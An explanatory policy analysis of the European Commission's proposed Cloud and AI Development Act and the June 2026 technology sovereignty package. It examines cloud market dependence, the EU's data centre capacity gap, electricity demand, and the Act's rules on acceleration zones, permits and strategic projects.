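# The European Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act and the June 2026 technology sovereignty package

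## What the Commission proposed in June 2026 and why

The Cloud and AI Development Act ("the Act") is a regulation that the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed on 3 June 2026. It is meant to address the EU's shortage of computing capacity and its dependence on cloud and AI providers from outside the EU. The Act can become law only if the European Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the Member States sit, agree on a text, which may differ from the Commission's proposal.

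The Act belongs to a package on "technological sovereignty" that the Commission presented that day after multiple delays, according to *EU Unveils Sweeping Tech Sovereignty Push, Balancing Autonomy with Openness* (Jahangir, 2026). *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (Blancato, 2026) divides the package into two proposed laws and two strategic documents. This division matters legally because an EU regulation applies directly in every Member State, while a strategy only sets out what the Commission intends to do.

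| Part of the package | Subject | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and AI Development Act | Data centres, cloud services, AI development, public purchasing | Binding once Parliament and Council adopt it |
| Chips Act 2.0 | Semiconductor production, supply and demand | Binding once Parliament and Council adopt it |
| EU Open Source Strategy | Software whose code anyone may inspect, change and share | Not binding |
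| Strategic Roadmap for Digitalisation and AI in Energy | Data centres' use of electricity, AI in power grids | Not binding; relies on dialogue and voluntary commitments |

The division is less clear than it looks in the table. The Commission wrote some of the open source measures into the Act, where they would bind public bodies. It also attached a Delegated Regulation (a detailed rule the Commission makes under powers given by an earlier law) to the energy roadmap. The European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) says this rule would set up an EU-wide sustainability rating for data centres, with electronic labels.

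### Cloud computing and the companies that sell it

Cloud computing means renting computing power, storage or software over a network, on demand, instead of owning the machines. *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS), follows the EU's cybersecurity agency in sorting cloud services into three types. Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) provides raw processing, storage or networking, such as a virtual computer on which the customer installs an operating system. Platform as a service (PaaS) adds the tools customers need to build and run their own programs; examples are Microsoft's Azure App Service and Google's App Engine. Software as a service (SaaS) provides a finished program, such as office software or videoconferencing.

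Training the large AI models behind chatbots takes high-performance computing, which the cloud can supply, and running them takes powerful servers. A company that did not rent this capacity would have to buy and maintain it, at high cost and with less flexibility. But the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the Technological Sovereignty Package* goes too far in stating that "There is no AI without cloud computing." As EPRS points out, simple AI models may need no cloud at all, and a small language model can run on an ordinary computer once trained.

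The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) defines cloud computing services to include remote access to a hosted AI system. The definition covers only the hosting and delivery, not the AI system itself or its underlying model, so a rule about cloud services would not automatically apply to whose model a ministry uses.

Three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, dominate this business and are usually called hyperscalers because of their size. They also benefit from having bundled infrastructure, platforms and applications into tightly integrated offerings, as the think tank Open Future stresses in *Cloud infrastructure as a foundation for digital sovereignty* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft each sell more than 200 cloud services, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), which accompanies the proposal. The French providers OVHcloud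 and Scaleway offer around 80. The Commission considers the European services equivalent in quality, but a customer who wants the full range has to buy from several suppliers.

The Commission's case centres on market figures from the research firm Synergy Research Group. European providers' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, and *European Cloud Providers' Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) found that it hardly changed after that. The European providers' revenue more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion, and the hyperscalers took most of the growth. The largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have 2% each.

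The Commission's memorandum to the Act puts the three hyperscalers' combined share at "over 70%". Synergy's own figure is 70%, and IE University (2026) estimates 65 to 70%. Synergy's data cover infrastructure, platforms and privately hosted clouds but leave out applications, a segment in which some European firms do well. Its "Europe" also includes the United Kingdom, one of the two largest cloud markets on the continent, so the Commission is describing the EU with figures for a wider area. Even allowing for both points, European providers are in a weak position. The figures are also more than a year old, and the market is changing fast. Worldwide, the three companies' combined share fell from 67% in the second quarter of 2024 to 63% two years later, according to Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026), which gives no European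 split.

The Commission's impact assessment first attributes the gap between US and European cloud providers to American public spending. The CIA awarded Amazon a $600 million cloud contract in 2013, and further large government contracts gave US providers steady revenue while European demand was only emerging. Greater capital investment widened the gap. Google spent $9.6 billion on data centres worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, while OVHcloud's capital expenditure for that entire financial year was €361.4 million. Fees for moving data out, proprietary formats and long contracts also keep customers with their current provider, even when a cheaper one exists.

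The Commission wants European providers to reach 30% of the market by 2035, as Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share* reported. That would return them to roughly their 2017 share, in a far bigger market. In July 2025, John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, pointed out that US companies were investing some €10 billion a quarter in Europe, and he thought European firms were unlikely to shift the overall shares much. He was extrapolating from a market without the Act, which is a reasonable baseline and shows how much the Act would have to change.

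### Sovereignty and the two risks behind it

The Commission defines technological sovereignty as Europe's ability to "develop, control and scale" the technologies, infrastructure, services and data that its economy, security and society rely on, while reducing strategic dependencies and resisting foreign interference. It says this does not mean isolation, protectionism or decoupling from the world economy.

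If an American company builds a data centre in Poland, the EU gains computing capacity but no additional control. The Commission separates the two in its analysis, counting capacity inside the EU regardless of who owns it and measuring dependence by where providers have their headquarters. Since non-European companies are driving most of the current expansion, a policy that only made building easier could relieve the shortage while increasing the EU's dependence on those companies.

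The Commission argues that dependence carries two risks even when the service is good, and the first is foreign access to data. Some states have extraterritorial laws that let them order companies under their jurisdiction to hand over data held abroad or stop a service there. The most discussed example in Europe is the US CLOUD Act (the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act). Under it, American criminal investigators can use a legal demand to make a provider under US jurisdiction disclose data wherever it is stored, without involving a European court or authority. To obtain the content of communications, they need a warrant, which requires probable cause. Separately, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government direct American providers to assist in surveillance of foreigners outside the United States.

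A Microsoft representative told the French Senate under oath that the company could not guarantee that French data would never reach US authorities. The representative was acknowledging that US law could compel such a disclosure, not that one had happened. That possibility may be enough to dissuade a health ministry from storing patient records with a US provider. Hyperscalers have responded with "sovereign" versions of their services, but the Commission considers the core problem unsolved because the provider is still subject to foreign law.

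The Commission reads the US CLOUD Act as applying to any provider with a sufficient presence in the United States, so even a European-owned company with American operations could be subject to it.

The other risk is that a foreign government could use sanctions or economic pressure to make a provider cut off a European customer. The Commission says this has already happened to the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, who lost access to a service after the United States imposed sanctions on him. The Commission's Dutch example, in which no service was cut off, better shows how customers become exposed to this risk. Solvinity, a Dutch cloud provider, hosts part of the system that 16.5 million people in the Netherlands use to prove their identity to the tax office and other public bodies. Kyndryl, an American IT company, planned to buy Solvinity. After the sale,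 a foreign measure against Kyndryl's European business could have locked most of the population out of public services, even though no ministry had changed supplier. This is why who controls a company, as well as where it is based, became central to the Act.

Some of the other harms the Commission lists have little to do with foreign governments, such as outages at Amazon and the price increases of 800% to 1,500% that users reported after Broadcom bought the software maker VMware. These harms come from relying on too few suppliers, and a dominant European provider could cause them too.

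### From the Draghi report to the proposal

The Act began as a recommendation in the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. Draghi found that the EU relied on non-EU suppliers for over 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, and argued that computing and AI would drive long-term growth. The Commission followed up in April 2025 with its AI Continent Action Plan, which aimed to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years.

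The Commission ran a public consultation from April to July 2025. It drew 436 responses, made up of 243 answers to a questionnaire and 193 submissions to a call for evidence. The Commission also held more than 100 bilateral meetings and discussed its options with Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

On 5 December 2025 the Council called for the Act to include common criteria for sovereign cloud services. The Commission's impact assessment ties the Council's concern with dependence and extraterritorial laws to "highly critical use cases", but the preamble of the Act cites the same Council conclusions without that qualification. The difference matters because the Act would set a minimum requirement for all public purchases of cloud services, critical or not.

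The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments before a proposal can go ahead, rejected this one twice. The Board's *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) contains its three opinions. After meeting in January 2026, the Board objected that the Commission had not established why European providers were losing ground, had not clearly defined "sovereign" solutions, and had presented benefit-to-cost ratios that were "not plausible". It also rejected a version from late February, finding that the benefits still looked overestimated, that the analysis omitted the costs of changing provider, and that assumptions the Commission itself admitted were arbitrary appeared to drive the results.

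A second rejection is normally final unless the service responsible gets political backing to continue. The Commission submitted a third version on 30 April and received a positive opinion on 8 May, less than four weeks before publication. The Board still wanted the Commission to include migration costs in the summary of costs and benefits, and to better justify its assumptions about how many public uses would need each level of protection. The Commission reports only this last opinion in the memorandum to the Act and leaves out the two earlier rejections, which are relevant to judging the proposal's economic estimates.

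### Five titles and two legal bases

The Act has 48 articles in five titles. Well over half of them sit in Title IV, which deals with sovereignty and public purchasing.

| Title | Articles | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1–2 | Set out the subject matter and definitions |
| II | 3–9 | Create research and deployment programmes, the Cloud and AI Leadership Initiatives; require national cloud and AI strategies; direct computing time to selected AI projects |
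| III | 10–15 | Create acceleration zones, where data centres would get permits faster; let the Commission select strategic projects for special support; monitor the capacity gap |
| IV | 16–44 | Grade cloud services at four assurance levels, by their protection against foreign access and disruption; limit what public bodies may buy; provide for joint purchasing, shared public clouds and open source |
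| V | 45–48 | Give the Commission powers to add detailed rules; require a review after five years; fix the dates of application |

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and the Commission bases its proposal on two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 173(3) is the legal basis for the Leadership Initiatives in Title II of the proposal. It allows measures to strengthen the competitiveness of industry but not the harmonisation of national laws. The rules on data centres and cloud services are based on Article 114, which allows harmonisation only if its purpose is to improve the EU's internal market.

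The internal-market argument for data centres is that permit procedures and sustainability requirements differ between countries, so investors have to deal with each set separately. The Commission argues similarly for cloud services. France already requires certain sensitive data to be held by providers with its national SecNumCloud certificate, and if other governments write their own tests, a provider that qualifies in one country may fail in another. That is a real obstacle to trade within the EU, but the main reason the Commission gives for Title IV is the reach of foreign governments. The most contested part of the Act would therefore rest on a legal basis meant for a different problem.

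## How much computing capacity the EU lacks

The data centre industry measures capacity in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW) of electrical power, because the power supply limits how many servers a building can run. The figure usually refers to the IT load, the power available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling. It is only a rough guide to how much computing a site can do, because newer chips perform more operations per watt than older ones and an idle server takes up as much capacity as a busy one. The European Commission estimates the current shortage in gigawatts, but suggests in its impact assessment that later monitoring should measure computing operations instead and also track utilisation, the share of capacity in use.

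### Capacity and demand in 2025

The Commission puts the EU's installed capacity at 12.4 GW in 2025 and estimates that demand was almost 3 GW higher. The capacity figure is from the European Commission's *Study on Cloud and AI Development in the EU* (2026), which Technopolis, Wavestone and four other organisations carried out. They counted commercial sites listed in an online directory, others found through a survey, and the hyperscalers' publicly known sites. They left out data centres that companies run for their own use, which include most high-performance computing facilities. The figure therefore covers ordinary cloud capacity better than capacity for training large AI models, which the EU supports separately through its AI gigafactories.

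The EU has 20% of the world's installed capacity and the United States 42%, although their economies are of similar size. If the EU's 12.4 GW is 20%, the United States has about 26 GW and all other countries, including China, about 24 GW. The European Commission also cites a 2022 comparison of 12 MW per 100,000 people in the United States and 1 MW in Europe. That twelvefold gap does not fit the newer figures, which work out at 2.75 MW per 100,000 people in the EU and slightly under 8 MW in the United States, or nearly three times as much.

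China's experience shows that installed computing capacity is not necessarily useful. A state programme launched in 2022 led to a surge in public orders for data centres, and by July 2025 the government was planning a network to sell surplus computing power.

Europe's data centre market looks tight. Only 7.4% of space in the main markets is vacant, a record low, and asking prices for a 100 kW lease have risen by 51% since 2022. These figures are better evidence of a shortage than the 3 GW estimate, which depends on a judgement about what customers would have bought. However, some of the price rise may reflect higher electricity and construction costs.

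### The projection to 2036

The study projected supply and demand separately, assuming that current policies would continue. In the central scenario, supply grows by 12% a year to 42 GW in 2036. Demand grows by 13% a year to about 61 GW, leaving a gap of 19 GW. The gap is 12 GW in the low-growth scenario and 23 GW in the high-growth one. The scenarios differ in their assumptions about natural resources, the drivers of demand, technological innovation and how quickly the market responds.

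Over half of the 19 GW gap comes from the estimate of today's shortage. If supply and demand both grew by 12% a year, a 3 GW gap would widen to about 10 GW by 2036, even though supply would still meet the same share of demand. The rest comes from demand growing roughly one percentage point a year faster than supply, and nobody can forecast AI demand that precisely over eleven years. Fan, Wilson and colleagues note in *Data centre energy demand projections within shared socioeconomic pathways* that few studies look more than five years ahead.

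The supply side of the projection, at least, is consistent with another forecast. Rabobank's *The great electrification* (2026) projects that EU capacity will grow from around 10 GW to roughly 75 GW by 2040. At a constant annual growth rate, that would also mean about 42 GW in 2036.

The figures for 2030 are harder to reconcile. The European Commission warns that without the Act, North America and Asia-Pacific would expand faster and increase their share of the world's computing capacity. Yet the same document projects that, without the Act, EU capacity would reach 28 GW by 2030 and its share would rise from 20% to 23%. Growth of 12% a year would bring capacity to only 22 GW by then. Demand growing at 13% a year would also reach about 28 GW in 2030, so if the higher supply figure is right, the shortage would disappear without any new law. That supply figure derives from a Goldman Sachs forecast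 of world capacity, and differences in what each source counts may explain part of the discrepancy. Still, the case for a persistent gap is weaker than the agreement between the three scenarios suggests.

### What tripling would require

In its memorandum to the Act, the European Commission aims to triple the EU's computing capacity "in the next five-to-seven years". The impact assessment sets a stricter target of at least tripling it by 2030. Both documents set the goal of having enough capacity to meet the EU's needs by 2035. Capacity in Europe as a whole, not just the EU, grew from 10.5 GW in 2023 to 14.8 GW in 2025, exceeding forecasts, according to the trade magazine Intelligent CIO Europe.

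| Aim or trend | Capacity at the end | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Triple the 2025 level in five years, by 2030 | 37 GW | 25% |
| Triple the 2025 level in seven years, by 2032 | 37 GW | 17% |
| Meet projected demand by 2035 | about 54 GW | 16% |
| Projected supply in 2036 without the Act | 42 GW | 12% |
| Growth in Europe as a whole, 2023–2025 | 14.8 GW | 18% |

Tripling in seven years would therefore require slightly slower growth than Europe has just had. To triple by 2030, the EU would have to add about 5 GW a year, while the whole of Europe added about 2 GW a year between 2023 and 2025. The memorandum's deadline is also vague. The AI Continent Action Plan already set a target of five to seven years in April 2025. If the Commission now counts from June 2026, the deadline has moved to 2031–2033, and the required growth falls to 15–20% a year.

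The Act could do little to help reach the 2030 target. The European Commission expects negotiations to finish in late 2027 and the Act to enter into force in early 2029, and it estimates that a data centre takes 32 months on average to go from planning to operation. In its modelling, the Commission nevertheless assumes that the measures start in 2027. Even with that earlier start, it expects them to raise the EU's share of world capacity to around 27% in 2030, or 33 GW, which is 4 GW short of tripling.

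### Where data centres are and what limits new ones

Germany, France, the Netherlands and Ireland have 65% of the EU's capacity, mostly around Frankfurt, Paris, Amsterdam and Dublin. Operators chose these cities for their network connections and business customers, and Dublin also for Ireland's low corporate tax. Data centres now account for 22% of Ireland's electricity demand. The grid operator feared an overload and in effect stopped accepting new applications from data centres in Dublin, which reportedly stalled €8–10 billion of investment. Amsterdam imposed its latest moratorium on new data centres in 2023.

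The Commission wants computing capacity spread more evenly across the EU, partly because distance causes delay. Data takes 10 to 15 milliseconds to travel from Poland to Frankfurt and back, compared with under 5 between Frankfurt and Amsterdam. The difference may matter to a financial technology company in Warsaw, but a person using a chatbot would not notice it.

Grid access is probably the hardest limit. A connection takes three to five years in newer markets such as Italy and Spain and seven to ten in the established hubs, and some projects face delays of up to 13 years. The Commission attributes these waits to congestion and a lack of grid capacity. Faster permits, the main remedy in the Act's data centre rules, are of limited use to a site that has to wait seven years for a grid connection.

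Electricity is also expensive in the EU. The Commission compares an average industrial price of €0.19 per kilowatt-hour in the EU with €0.09 in the United States and €0.08 in China, and estimates that electricity makes up 40–50% of a data centre's operating costs. But the EU price is for customers using 500 to 1,999 megawatt-hours a year. One megawatt of servers running constantly uses 8,760 megawatt-hours a year, so almost every commercial data centre uses more than that range, and large customers usually pay less. Price also doesn't explain where companies build. Ireland is a major hub despite having the highest price in the Commission's comparison, at almost €0.30, while Finland's €0.10 is close to the American level.

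Suitable land needs power, water and fast network connections. Large cloud companies have made it scarcer by buying sites and reserving energy capacity without building data centres. Capital is also a constraint, since AI computing infrastructure can cost ten to thirty times as much as an ordinary data centre. Over the past five years, 58% of the world's data centre investment went to the United States, while European investors treated data centres as a niche. That may be changing, as Intelligent CIO Europe reports expected investment of €176 billion in Europe from 2026 to 2031.

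### The electricity a tripled capacity would use

Converting IT load into electricity use also requires the power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its IT equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.25, every kilowatt-hour used by IT equipment requires another 0.25 kilowatt-hours for cooling and other overheads. The European Commission estimates that the EU average was 1.29 in 2025 and expects it to fall to 1.23 by 2036 without the Act.

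Suppose the EU triples its capacity to 37.2 GW:

1. At full power for all 8,760 hours of the year, the IT equipment would use 326 terawatt-hours (TWh).
2. Equipment rarely runs at full power. The Commission's figures for 2036 imply an average of about 63%, which reduces the total to 205 TWh.
3. A PUE of 1.25 raises it to about 257 TWh.

The Commission estimates that EU data centres used 99 TWh in 2025, roughly 3% of EU electricity generation. At the same level of generation, 257 TWh would be about 8%. The share could be nearer 10%, because the Commission elsewhere equates 340 TWh with 13% of generation, which implies a smaller total. Better cooling would save only a little, because the servers themselves use most of the power. Cutting the PUE from 1.25 to 1.12, the level the Commission hopes to reach by 2036 with faster permits and sustainability conditions, would save 27 TWh.

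The Commission expects grid capacity to become a limiting factor in several Member States in the early 2030s, once data centres use more than 200 TWh. It accepts that, with the national measures it prefers, data centres would use 408 TWh in 2036 instead of 314 TWh. Cumulative emissions over the decade would be 82 million tonnes of CO₂ higher, even though emissions per gigawatt of capacity would be lower.

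### What the energy roadmap adds

The Strategic Roadmap for Digitalisation and AI in Energy is meant to help the grid absorb this growth. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the package treats data centres as able to provide flexibility as well as consume power. An operator could, for example, postpone computing jobs or draw on batteries when electricity is scarce. But customers pay for servers that are always available, and Arthur Cox advises developers to consider how flexibility obligations would fit with their service contracts. The Commission is preparing a model agreement between data centre operators, energy companies and public authorities for the second half of 2026, and may consider legislation.

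Alongside the roadmap, the European Commission planned to begin work on minimum performance standards for data centres. The Act would identify sustainable data centres using the sustainability rating that accompanies the roadmap.

These measures don't provide for new power lines. The separate European Grids Package may do more to shorten the wait for a grid connection, because it encourages Member States to consider how ready a project is and how well it suits the grid, instead of connecting whoever applied first. That could free some of the grid capacity that companies have reserved but don't use.

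### Monitoring without a binding target

Article 15 would require the European Commission to monitor the capacity gap. The Commission intends to do this through its existing yearly review under the Digital Decade Policy Programme, which sets the EU's digital targets for 2030. That programme has a target for edge nodes (small computing sites close to users) but none for data centres, and the Act would not add a binding one.

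The option the European Commission preferred in its impact assessment went further, with an EU-wide target in megawatts that Member States would have had to reach collectively by 2035. Such a target would have been difficult to enforce, since no single government would have been responsible for missing it. The Commission also concedes that nobody can know today exactly how much capacity the EU will need. Given that uncertainty, monitoring is more defensible than a fixed target, but it leaves the tripling of capacity as a political aim that no government would be obliged to meet.

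### Whether more data centres would help European providers

The European Data Centre Association (EUDCA, 2026), whose members would benefit from faster building, welcomed the Act as an important step towards meeting the need for computing capacity. The French AI company Mistral AI has warned that a lack of data centres could hinder the development and use of AI in Europe.

Analysts cited by the European Commission instead see a lack of stable demand as the main obstacle. They argue that European cloud providers can grow only if they have anchor customers, meaning large buyers whose long contracts justify investment. On this view, being allowed to build faster does little for a provider without orders. The Commission has responded by combining the data centre rules with public purchasing rules meant to supply that demand.

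The Commission cites a forecast that Amazon, Microsoft and Google will account for 65% of demand for data centres in Europe by 2028. If they took the same share of the 25 GW that tripling would add, they would get about 16 GW. The Commission does not propose to exclude them, and operators of any nationality could use the faster procedures. It argues that European companies would benefit where they build data centres themselves or rent space in new ones, and that shorter delays matter most to mid-sized European sites of 5 to 25 MW, which have tighter margins. It expects the measures to raise the average annual return on a data centre project from 9.86% to 10.70%, enough to bring some projects within the range investors look for.

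That answer is plausible for data centre operators but weaker for cloud providers. A European cloud company can rent space in a data centre that an American or Asian investor has financed, so it does not need to own one. But hyperscalers often lease the space before the building opens, leaving smaller customers with what remains, on worse terms. Extra capacity would help those customers only if it grew faster than the hyperscalers' demand, or if Member States reserved part of it for other users.

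## Acceleration zones, permits and strategic data centre projects

A company that wants to build a data centre in the EU usually needs approval from several authorities, which often don't coordinate their decisions on zoning, building, environmental effects, and water and electricity connections. Bulgaria's zoning rules have no category for data centres, and Poland requires different permits for different types of data centre. The European Commission counts these procedures among the causes of the capacity shortage, and some governments have already tried to simplify them. France designates suitable areas in advance, Germany lets authorities process permits in parallel, and Finland steers data centres towards existing industrial land.

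Articles 10 to 13 of the Act would make something like the French approach compulsory across the EU. Governments would choose zones for data centres and settle many of the permits before a developer applied. Article 14 would let the Commission select individual projects for support, inside or outside these zones.

### How governments would choose the zones

Article 10 of the European Commission's proposal would require every Member State where "data centre capacity is being deployed" to designate at least one acceleration zone within six months of the Act's entry into force. The government would have to consider eight aspects:

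1. the location and size of the site, and the smallest and largest facilities that would fit on it;
2. present and future grid capacity, and the scope for energy storage and clean power generation on site;
3. present and future network connections;
4. whether the zone could help to phase out old copper telecoms networks;
5. facilities that could reuse the data centres' waste heat;
6. the steps it has taken to speed up permits there;
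7. a preference for brownfield sites, which earlier users have already developed, over greenfield land;
8. whether the site could operate sustainably, with limited environmental impact and resilience to climate change.

The Act sets no minimum for any of these, so a government could designate a site with a weak grid connection as long as it had considered the grid. The brownfield preference helps because a site with an existing connection avoids much of the wait for power, but the Commission acknowledges that such sites can be too small for large projects.

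Even a large country would need to designate only one acceleration zone. Germany could comply with a single site near Frankfurt, which would not advance the Commission's aim of spreading capacity more evenly. Under Article 15, the Commission could identify underserved areas for later use as zones, but it could not require governments to designate them. It is also unclear whether a country with no data centres under construction would have to designate a zone, even though it may need new capacity the most.

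Electricity gets the most detailed treatment. Governments would analyse the energy needs of current and future zones and the effect on greenhouse gas emissions, first when they designate a zone and then at least every three years. Grid operators would have to take "due account" of the results in their network development plans, so that they could build lines and substations before developers apply. This is the measure in these articles most likely to shorten the wait for a grid connection, though mainly for later projects, since new lines take years to build. But Article 10 requires the analysis only "where appropriate", while the preamble calls for one for each zone. The article also does not oblige grid operators to invest.

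The six-month deadline conflicts with the Act's timetable. Under Article 48, the Act would enter into force twenty days after publication but apply only a year later, with no exception for Article 10. Governments would therefore have to designate zones six months before the article requiring them applied. If the Act entered into force in early 2029, as the Commission expects, zones would be due in mid-2029, but the rules would not apply until early 2030. The Commission would struggle to enforce the deadline before then, and any government still without a zone when the rules took effect would already be late. Parliament and Council could solve this by making Article 10 apply from entry into force or by moving the deadline.

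The order of the tasks is also odd, because governments would choose the land before they had to finish their national cloud and AI strategies. Those strategies, which must include measures to support data centres, would be due after twelve months. In its impact assessment, the Commission had envisaged choosing the areas on the basis of a national data centre strategy.

Markeviciute (2026), in *EU's cloud and AI development act gets mixed reception*, calls six months a tight window for fitting compliant zones into complex local planning rules. The objection is fair, because a government would also have to involve local authorities, telecoms companies and grid operators in that time. Article 10 relieves some of the pressure because local planners would only have to consider adding data centres to their development plans, with no deadline for doing so.

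### Rules and help inside a zone

Article 11 covers sustainability and companies that reserve land or power without using it. A government that sets sustainability requirements in a zone would have to use indicators from existing EU energy efficiency rules, such as energy and water use. This would standardise what governments measure, but each could still choose its own thresholds or set no requirements. Investors would therefore still face national differences, such as Germany's existing obligations on renewable energy and heat recovery.

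The indicators come from the first phase of the EU's sustainability rating scheme for data centres. The European Commission relies on that scheme to identify sustainable data centres, but no benefit in Articles 10 to 14 depends on a data centre's rating. The impact assessment was stricter and would have reserved some zones for data centres of particular value to the EU, judged for instance by their sustainability rating. Under the Act, an inefficient data centre in a zone would get the same fast procedure as an efficient one, unless the government set its own conditions.

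EUDCA, the data centre operators' association, welcomed the link to the energy efficiency rules because it wants faster procedures for "best-in-class projects". The Act would go further and give the benefits to every project in a zone.

Article 11 would also require governments to allocate land, power and other resources on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms and to prevent "speculative reservation". This responds to hoarding by large cloud companies. But the Act doesn't define speculation or set a deadline after which a company loses an unused reservation. An operator that reserves 100 MW and builds 20 MW in the first three years may be hoarding, or it may be building in phases as customers sign up. Each government would have to decide for itself how to tell the difference.

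Article 12 would give operators in a zone the right to help from a single information point with all the authorisations they need, throughout the life of the project. This help could cover building permits, environmental assessments, water abstraction and applications for grid connections. Governments could use the existing information points for telecoms networks, which also settle disputes. Staff would have to pay particular attention to small and medium-sized companies.

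The information point would coordinate the procedures, but the responsible authorities would still make the decisions. The Commission's impact assessment had proposed a broader system, with a national facilitator for all data centre projects who could escalate problems for rapid resolution. Because the right would apply only in acceleration zones, the Act would do little to support the Commission's more general goal that, by 2030, operators anywhere in the EU should get all their permits in less than 18 months.

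### The baseline permit and the 12-month limit

Article 13 contains the main change for developers. For each zone, the government would carry out the necessary environmental assessments and planning procedures itself and then issue an "aggregated baseline permit" authorising data centres there. A developer would need further permits only for activities that the baseline permit doesn't cover.

How much work the baseline permit would save depends on what counts as an "installation-specific permit", which Article 13 excludes but the proposal does not define. A cautious authority could include a great deal, such as the building's design, backup generators and water abstraction, leaving the baseline permit as little more than zoning approval. Recital 41, part of the preamble, instead describes the exclusion as covering grid connection permits. A recital can help a court interpret an article but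 cannot replace it, so Parliament and Council would do well to make the two match.

Leaving out grid connection permits matters less than it may seem, because finding or building grid capacity is what takes years, and a permit cannot supply it. The Commission's impact assessment also notes that, since 2024, EU law has given applicants the right to information on the treatment of their connection request within three months.

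The Act also sets no deadline for issuing the baseline permit. A government could designate a zone on time and then take years to complete the assessments. Developers would meanwhile have to obtain the missing permits themselves.

The permit procedure for an individual project could last no longer than 12 months from submission of a "comprehensive application". This is stricter than the 18 months in the Commission's impact assessment, which excluded environmental assessments. Governments could set shorter limits. Data centres in zones would receive any special status that national law gives to projects of the highest national significance, but countries without such a status would not have to create one.

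The permit deadline runs only from the date the application is complete, and authorities and applicants may disagree about when that is. Article 13 doesn't provide for automatic approval or any other consequence if an authority misses the deadline. It also doesn't mention court appeals, which can matter more than the first decision. Apple abandoned a planned data centre at Athenry in Ireland in 2018 after planning delays, and the Commission cites the case to show how local opposition and appeals prolong the process.

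Article 13 also relies on a separate regulation that the Commission has proposed. It would streamline environmental assessments for projects in all sectors and add a "toolbox" of more favourable rules for strategic ones. The Act would class every data centre in an acceleration zone as a strategic project under that regulation, giving it access to the toolbox. EU law doesn't make an environmental impact assessment mandatory for data centres, but Member States often require one, so faster assessments could save significant time. The time saved would depend on the version of the toolbox that Parliament and Council adopt, and they had not yet adopted the regulation when the Commission proposed the Act.

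The Commission justifies this treatment partly on the grounds that data centres contribute to climate and environmental goals, for example through smarter grids and the integration of clean energy. Some do, but the Act would not require data centres in a zone to do so, and the Commission expects its measures to increase electricity use and cumulative emissions.

### A 100-megawatt project inside and outside a zone

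A hypothetical company applies for permits and a grid connection for a 100 MW data centre on the same day. By the European Commission's estimates, it would wait seven to ten years for grid power in Frankfurt and three to five in Spain. Permit times vary widely. In this example, permits outside a zone are assumed to take 24 months now, because the Commission presents less than 18 months as a goal for 2030. Construction is also assumed to take 24 months.

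| Site | Permits granted | Building finished | Grid power available | Data centre opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, outside a zone | Month 24 | Month 48 | Months 84–120 | Months 84–120 |
| Frankfurt, in a zone | Month 12 | Month 36 | Months 84–120 | Months 84–120 |
| Spain, outside a zone | Month 24 | Month 48 | Months 36–60 | Months 48–60 |
| Spain, in a zone | Month 12 | Month 36 | Months 36–60 | Months 36–60 |
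| Brownfield site with enough power, outside a zone | Month 24 | Month 48 | Already available | Month 48 |
| Brownfield site with enough power, in a zone | Month 12 | Month 36 | Already available | Month 36 |

In Frankfurt, the zone would not bring the opening forward. Even if permits outside the zone took four years, the building would be finished in month 72, a year before the earliest grid connection. In Spain, the company would gain a full year if power took three years to arrive, and nothing if it took four years or more. Only the brownfield site would be certain to gain the full year.

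The Act would help more if companies could not apply for permits and a grid connection in parallel. A company that had to get its permits before joining the grid queue would benefit from the whole year saved, even in Frankfurt. The European Grids Package could have a similar effect if it moves readier projects up the queue, since having permits makes a project readier. The zone could also shorten the wait for a connection if the government picked a site with spare grid capacity, so the choice of land under Article 10 may matter more than the 12-month limit.

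If permits speed up but grid connections remain slow, more data centres could generate their own power, because a company with a finished building and no connection has a strong reason to do so. According to the Commission, operators facing long waits increasingly consider this option, in some cases with gas turbines, which would significantly increase their direct emissions. Article 10 calls for governments to consider clean on-site generation but does not rule out gas.

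### What strategic project status would bring

Under Article 14, the Commission could designate data centres as strategic projects after an open call for expressions of interest. A project would have to meet at least two of five criteria. None of them concerns who owns the data centre, so one owned by an American hyperscaler might qualify.

| Criterion | How a foreign-owned data centre could meet it |
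|---|---|
| Directly supports essential public functions, such as research, education, healthcare or security | By running systems for hospitals or universities, within the limits on what public bodies may buy |
| Has highly sustainable or innovative features | By using advanced technology, such as submerging servers in a liquid that cools them without conducting electricity |
| Contributes to the stability and needs of the electricity grid, as the system operator evaluates them | By adding large clean power generation and storage facilities |
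| Supports the integration of chips, servers or quantum computers designed or made in the EU | By buying and installing them |
| Addresses a major computing shortage in an area identified under Article 15 and contributes significantly to the local economy | By building in such an area and creating enough local business |

A hyperscaler that built in an underserved region and added a solar park with large batteries could therefore meet two criteria without using European chips or serving a public body. It would first have to wait for the Commission to identify the area as underserved, because that criterion depends on monitoring under Article 15. The Commission could still decline to designate the project, because the Act says that it "may" designate projects that qualify.

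Funding would be harder to get than strategic status. According to the preamble, strategic projects should address a market failure and not crowd out private financing. A company that can pay for a data centre from its own profits would struggle to show a market failure. A smaller European operator that banks have turned down would have a better case, even with the same design.

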